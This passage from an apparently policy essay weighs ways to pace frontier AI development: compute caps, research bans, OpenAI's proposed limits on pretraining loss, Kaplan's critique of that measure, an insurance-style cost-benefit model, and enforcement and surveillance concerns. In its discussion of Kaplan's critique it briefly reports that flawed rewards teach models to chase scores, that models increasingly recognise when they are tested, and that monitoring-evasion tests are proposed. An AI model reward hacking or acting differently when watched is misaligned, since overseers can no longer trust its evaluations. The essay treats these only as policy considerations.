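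This is why they include a ban on research, though they expect it to be unpopular. If the ban held efficiency gains to 1.2-fold a year, the cap would still be a meaningful limit after a decade. The table may also overstate how much efficiency gains weaken the cap, since a cap that kept every training run small would limit the gains from methods that work best at large scale.

The research ban would be much harder to verify than the cap. Gundlach and colleagues studied over a decade of algorithmic progress with models of at most 29 million parameters, and people could run many experiments of that size on fewer than 16 chips. Elicitation can take even less compute. The four people who improved commercial agents with a simple log didn't train anything. The cap would also do little about whatever overhang remains in existing models.

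### OpenAI's proposal to limit loss

Pachocki's proposal to set limits on the loss of base models avoids part of this problem. According to the Free Press Journal, developers would promise not to cross an initial limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour much better, and a framework for successive limits would follow. One possible milestone is a successor to monitoring a model's written chain of thought. OpenAI also wants limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people, even if it is perfectly aligned, because people might be unable to control something vastly beyond their understanding.

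Under a limit on pretraining loss, a developer would have to stop at the agreed figure however efficient its methods became. A fixed compute cap would let models keep improving as efficiency rose. With the earlier illustrative exponent of 0.05 and no floor, a 243-fold gain in efficiency would lower the loss by 24%, from GPT-4's 0.91 to about 0.69. That is within the range where Pachocki expects new surprises. A METR employee quoted by thezvi prefers limiting loss to limiting compute for this reason, although he doubts that loss is exactly the right measure.

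The limit does nothing about post-training, however. On 4 December 2026 Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and set out the drawbacks of using loss as a limit. He compared OpenAI's losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. IT之家 gives these figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
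| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was much more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

Kaplan also warns that developers could manipulate the measure. If the test set consists of code, a company could train on less code, which would raise its measured loss without weakening the model much in other fields. Inspectors would also need the base model itself and a test set that nobody had trained on, while a compute cap requires only records from the data centre.

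He also worries that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where flawed rewards can teach models to chase scores. In Anthropic's recent tests, larger models behaved somewhat better, with an automated misalignment score of 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 and 2.67 for the much larger Fable 5.2. But Kaplan cautions that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so the comparison only weakly supports the worry.

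The proposal also doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). OpenAI says that perplexity should be used alongside other evaluations, so adding a limit on post-trained capability would fit its plan. Kaplan would combine capability benchmarks with direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up research, auditors inside each company and a waiting period before a new model helps build the next one.

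Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, suggest limiting all the compute that companies use to make AI more capable, so that a company could not escape a limit on pretraining by moving its chips to reinforcement learning. They would rather restrict some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. They ignore activities that need little compute, which keeps the rule manageable but leaves out the software improvements that a compute cap misses.

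### The case for an agreement as insurance

Someone who thinks superintelligence is probably decades away could still support an agreement, in the way that a homeowner buys fire insurance without expecting a fire. In its simplest form, the agreement is worthwhile if

p · V > K

where p is the chance that difficulty fails to provide enough time, V is the expected harm that the agreement would then avert, and K is its cost. V depends on how likely a catastrophe would be and on whether the agreement would work. Writing c for the chance of catastrophe, q for the chance that the agreement prevents it and H for the size of the loss, V is c · q · H, so the break-even probability is

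p* = K / (c · q · H)

Suppose that c is 10% and q is 50%. Scher and colleagues say that many experts put the risk of extinction from AI at around 10%. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI outperformed people at every task, so most gave a lower chance.

| Cost of the agreement, as a share of the possible loss | Break-even chance that difficulty fails |
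|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% |
| 0.5% | 10% |
| 1% | 20% |
| 5% | 100% |

If an agreement's drawbacks are small compared with the loss, it can be worthwhile even for someone who is 90% confident that the world has plenty of time. If they are at least 5% as bad as the loss, it isn't worthwhile even for someone certain that time is short. These numbers are invented, and a reader who thinks the risk of catastrophe is 1% would need to multiply every break-even probability by ten.

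Narayanan and Kapoor's objection adds a term. If AI turns out to be normal, an agreement that concentrates power and weakens resilience does harm beyond its direct cost. Calling this extra harm D, the condition becomes

p · V > K + (1 − p) · D

With a cost of 0.5% of the possible loss, an extra harm of the same size raises the break-even chance from 10% to about 18%. "AI as Normal Technology" would probably also reject the calculation, because nobody knows the probabilities well enough. This objection is fair, but it applies equally to anyone who rejects an agreement because they think superintelligence is far away.

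An agreement also has to be better than easier ways to gain time. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries might gain a couple of years before someone else did. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, however, concludes that the United States could slow down without necessarily losing its lead or needing an agreement with China. It estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If domestic law provided 20 of the 50 percentage points of protection assumed above, the break-even chance for an agreement costing 0.5% of the loss would rise from 10% to about 17%.

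ChinaTalk makes a stronger argument for slowing down than for stopping, because Chinese developers would still advance during a halt of several years, even with nobody to copy.

Governments can also start preparing for a halt before they decide on one. Scher and colleagues propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, then adding restrictions as political support grows. A register of AI chips would cost far less than a ban on training and would make a ban possible at short notice. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) considers a full pause a blunder if progress would later resume in a worse position. But he expects governments to try to control the speed of AI development soon, and thinks policymakers will adopt flawed mechanisms if nobody works out better ones now.

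### Replies on cost, enforcement and power

Scher and colleagues accept that under their agreement industry and financial markets would suffer losses, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections could expose secrets. People would also miss the benefits of better AI, such as the treatments for disease, scientific discoveries and stronger defences against cyberattacks that OpenAI mentions. The exceptions for narrow applications would save some of these benefits, but not those that depend on more capable general models. The loss would grow as the halt went on, and a treaty that lasted for decades could deprive many people of treatments.

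Enforcement is a more serious difficulty. The draft lets countries keep AI chips so that people can use today's models. A country that left the agreement could therefore start training before others had time to respond. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might give other countries a decade or more to respond, but would also end most of the permitted uses. Scher and colleagues rely instead on close monitoring and firm willingness to act, which could mean threatening a nuclear power over its data centres. They admit they can't predict how well the measures would work.

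They also concede that tracking chips and researchers could help an authoritarian government, but reply that the present path is worse, because if a private company built an aligned superintelligence, one to ten people might control it. This is a strong reply if superintelligence is near. If it is far off or never comes, governments would have gained surveillance powers, and the two leading powers would have gained a veto over AI research, without that danger to justify either. Narrow legal powers and shared oversight would reduce the risk, though the draft treaty starts with an executive council of only two members.

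Amodei thinks a halt is neither feasible nor desirable. Scher and colleagues partly agree that it isn't feasible, since they say neither the US nor the Chinese government was concerned enough in 2025 to accept their treaty. They think this could change if leaders understood the danger. Feasibility also depends partly on what people like Amodei support, so his own choices affect whether his prediction comes true.

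Whether a halt is undesirable depends mostly on how hard it is to make AI safe. In his second essay on pacing, which thezvi quotes, Amodei argues that the right choices can make the risks very small. Scher and colleagues think that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence and that solving the problem could take decades. Pachocki's view falls between these. In an essay published by OpenAI, he calls for "extreme caution" and expects that the present pace could continue into recursive self-improvement. But he says the company will keep looking for technical solutions and will hold back further scaling on its own when necessary.
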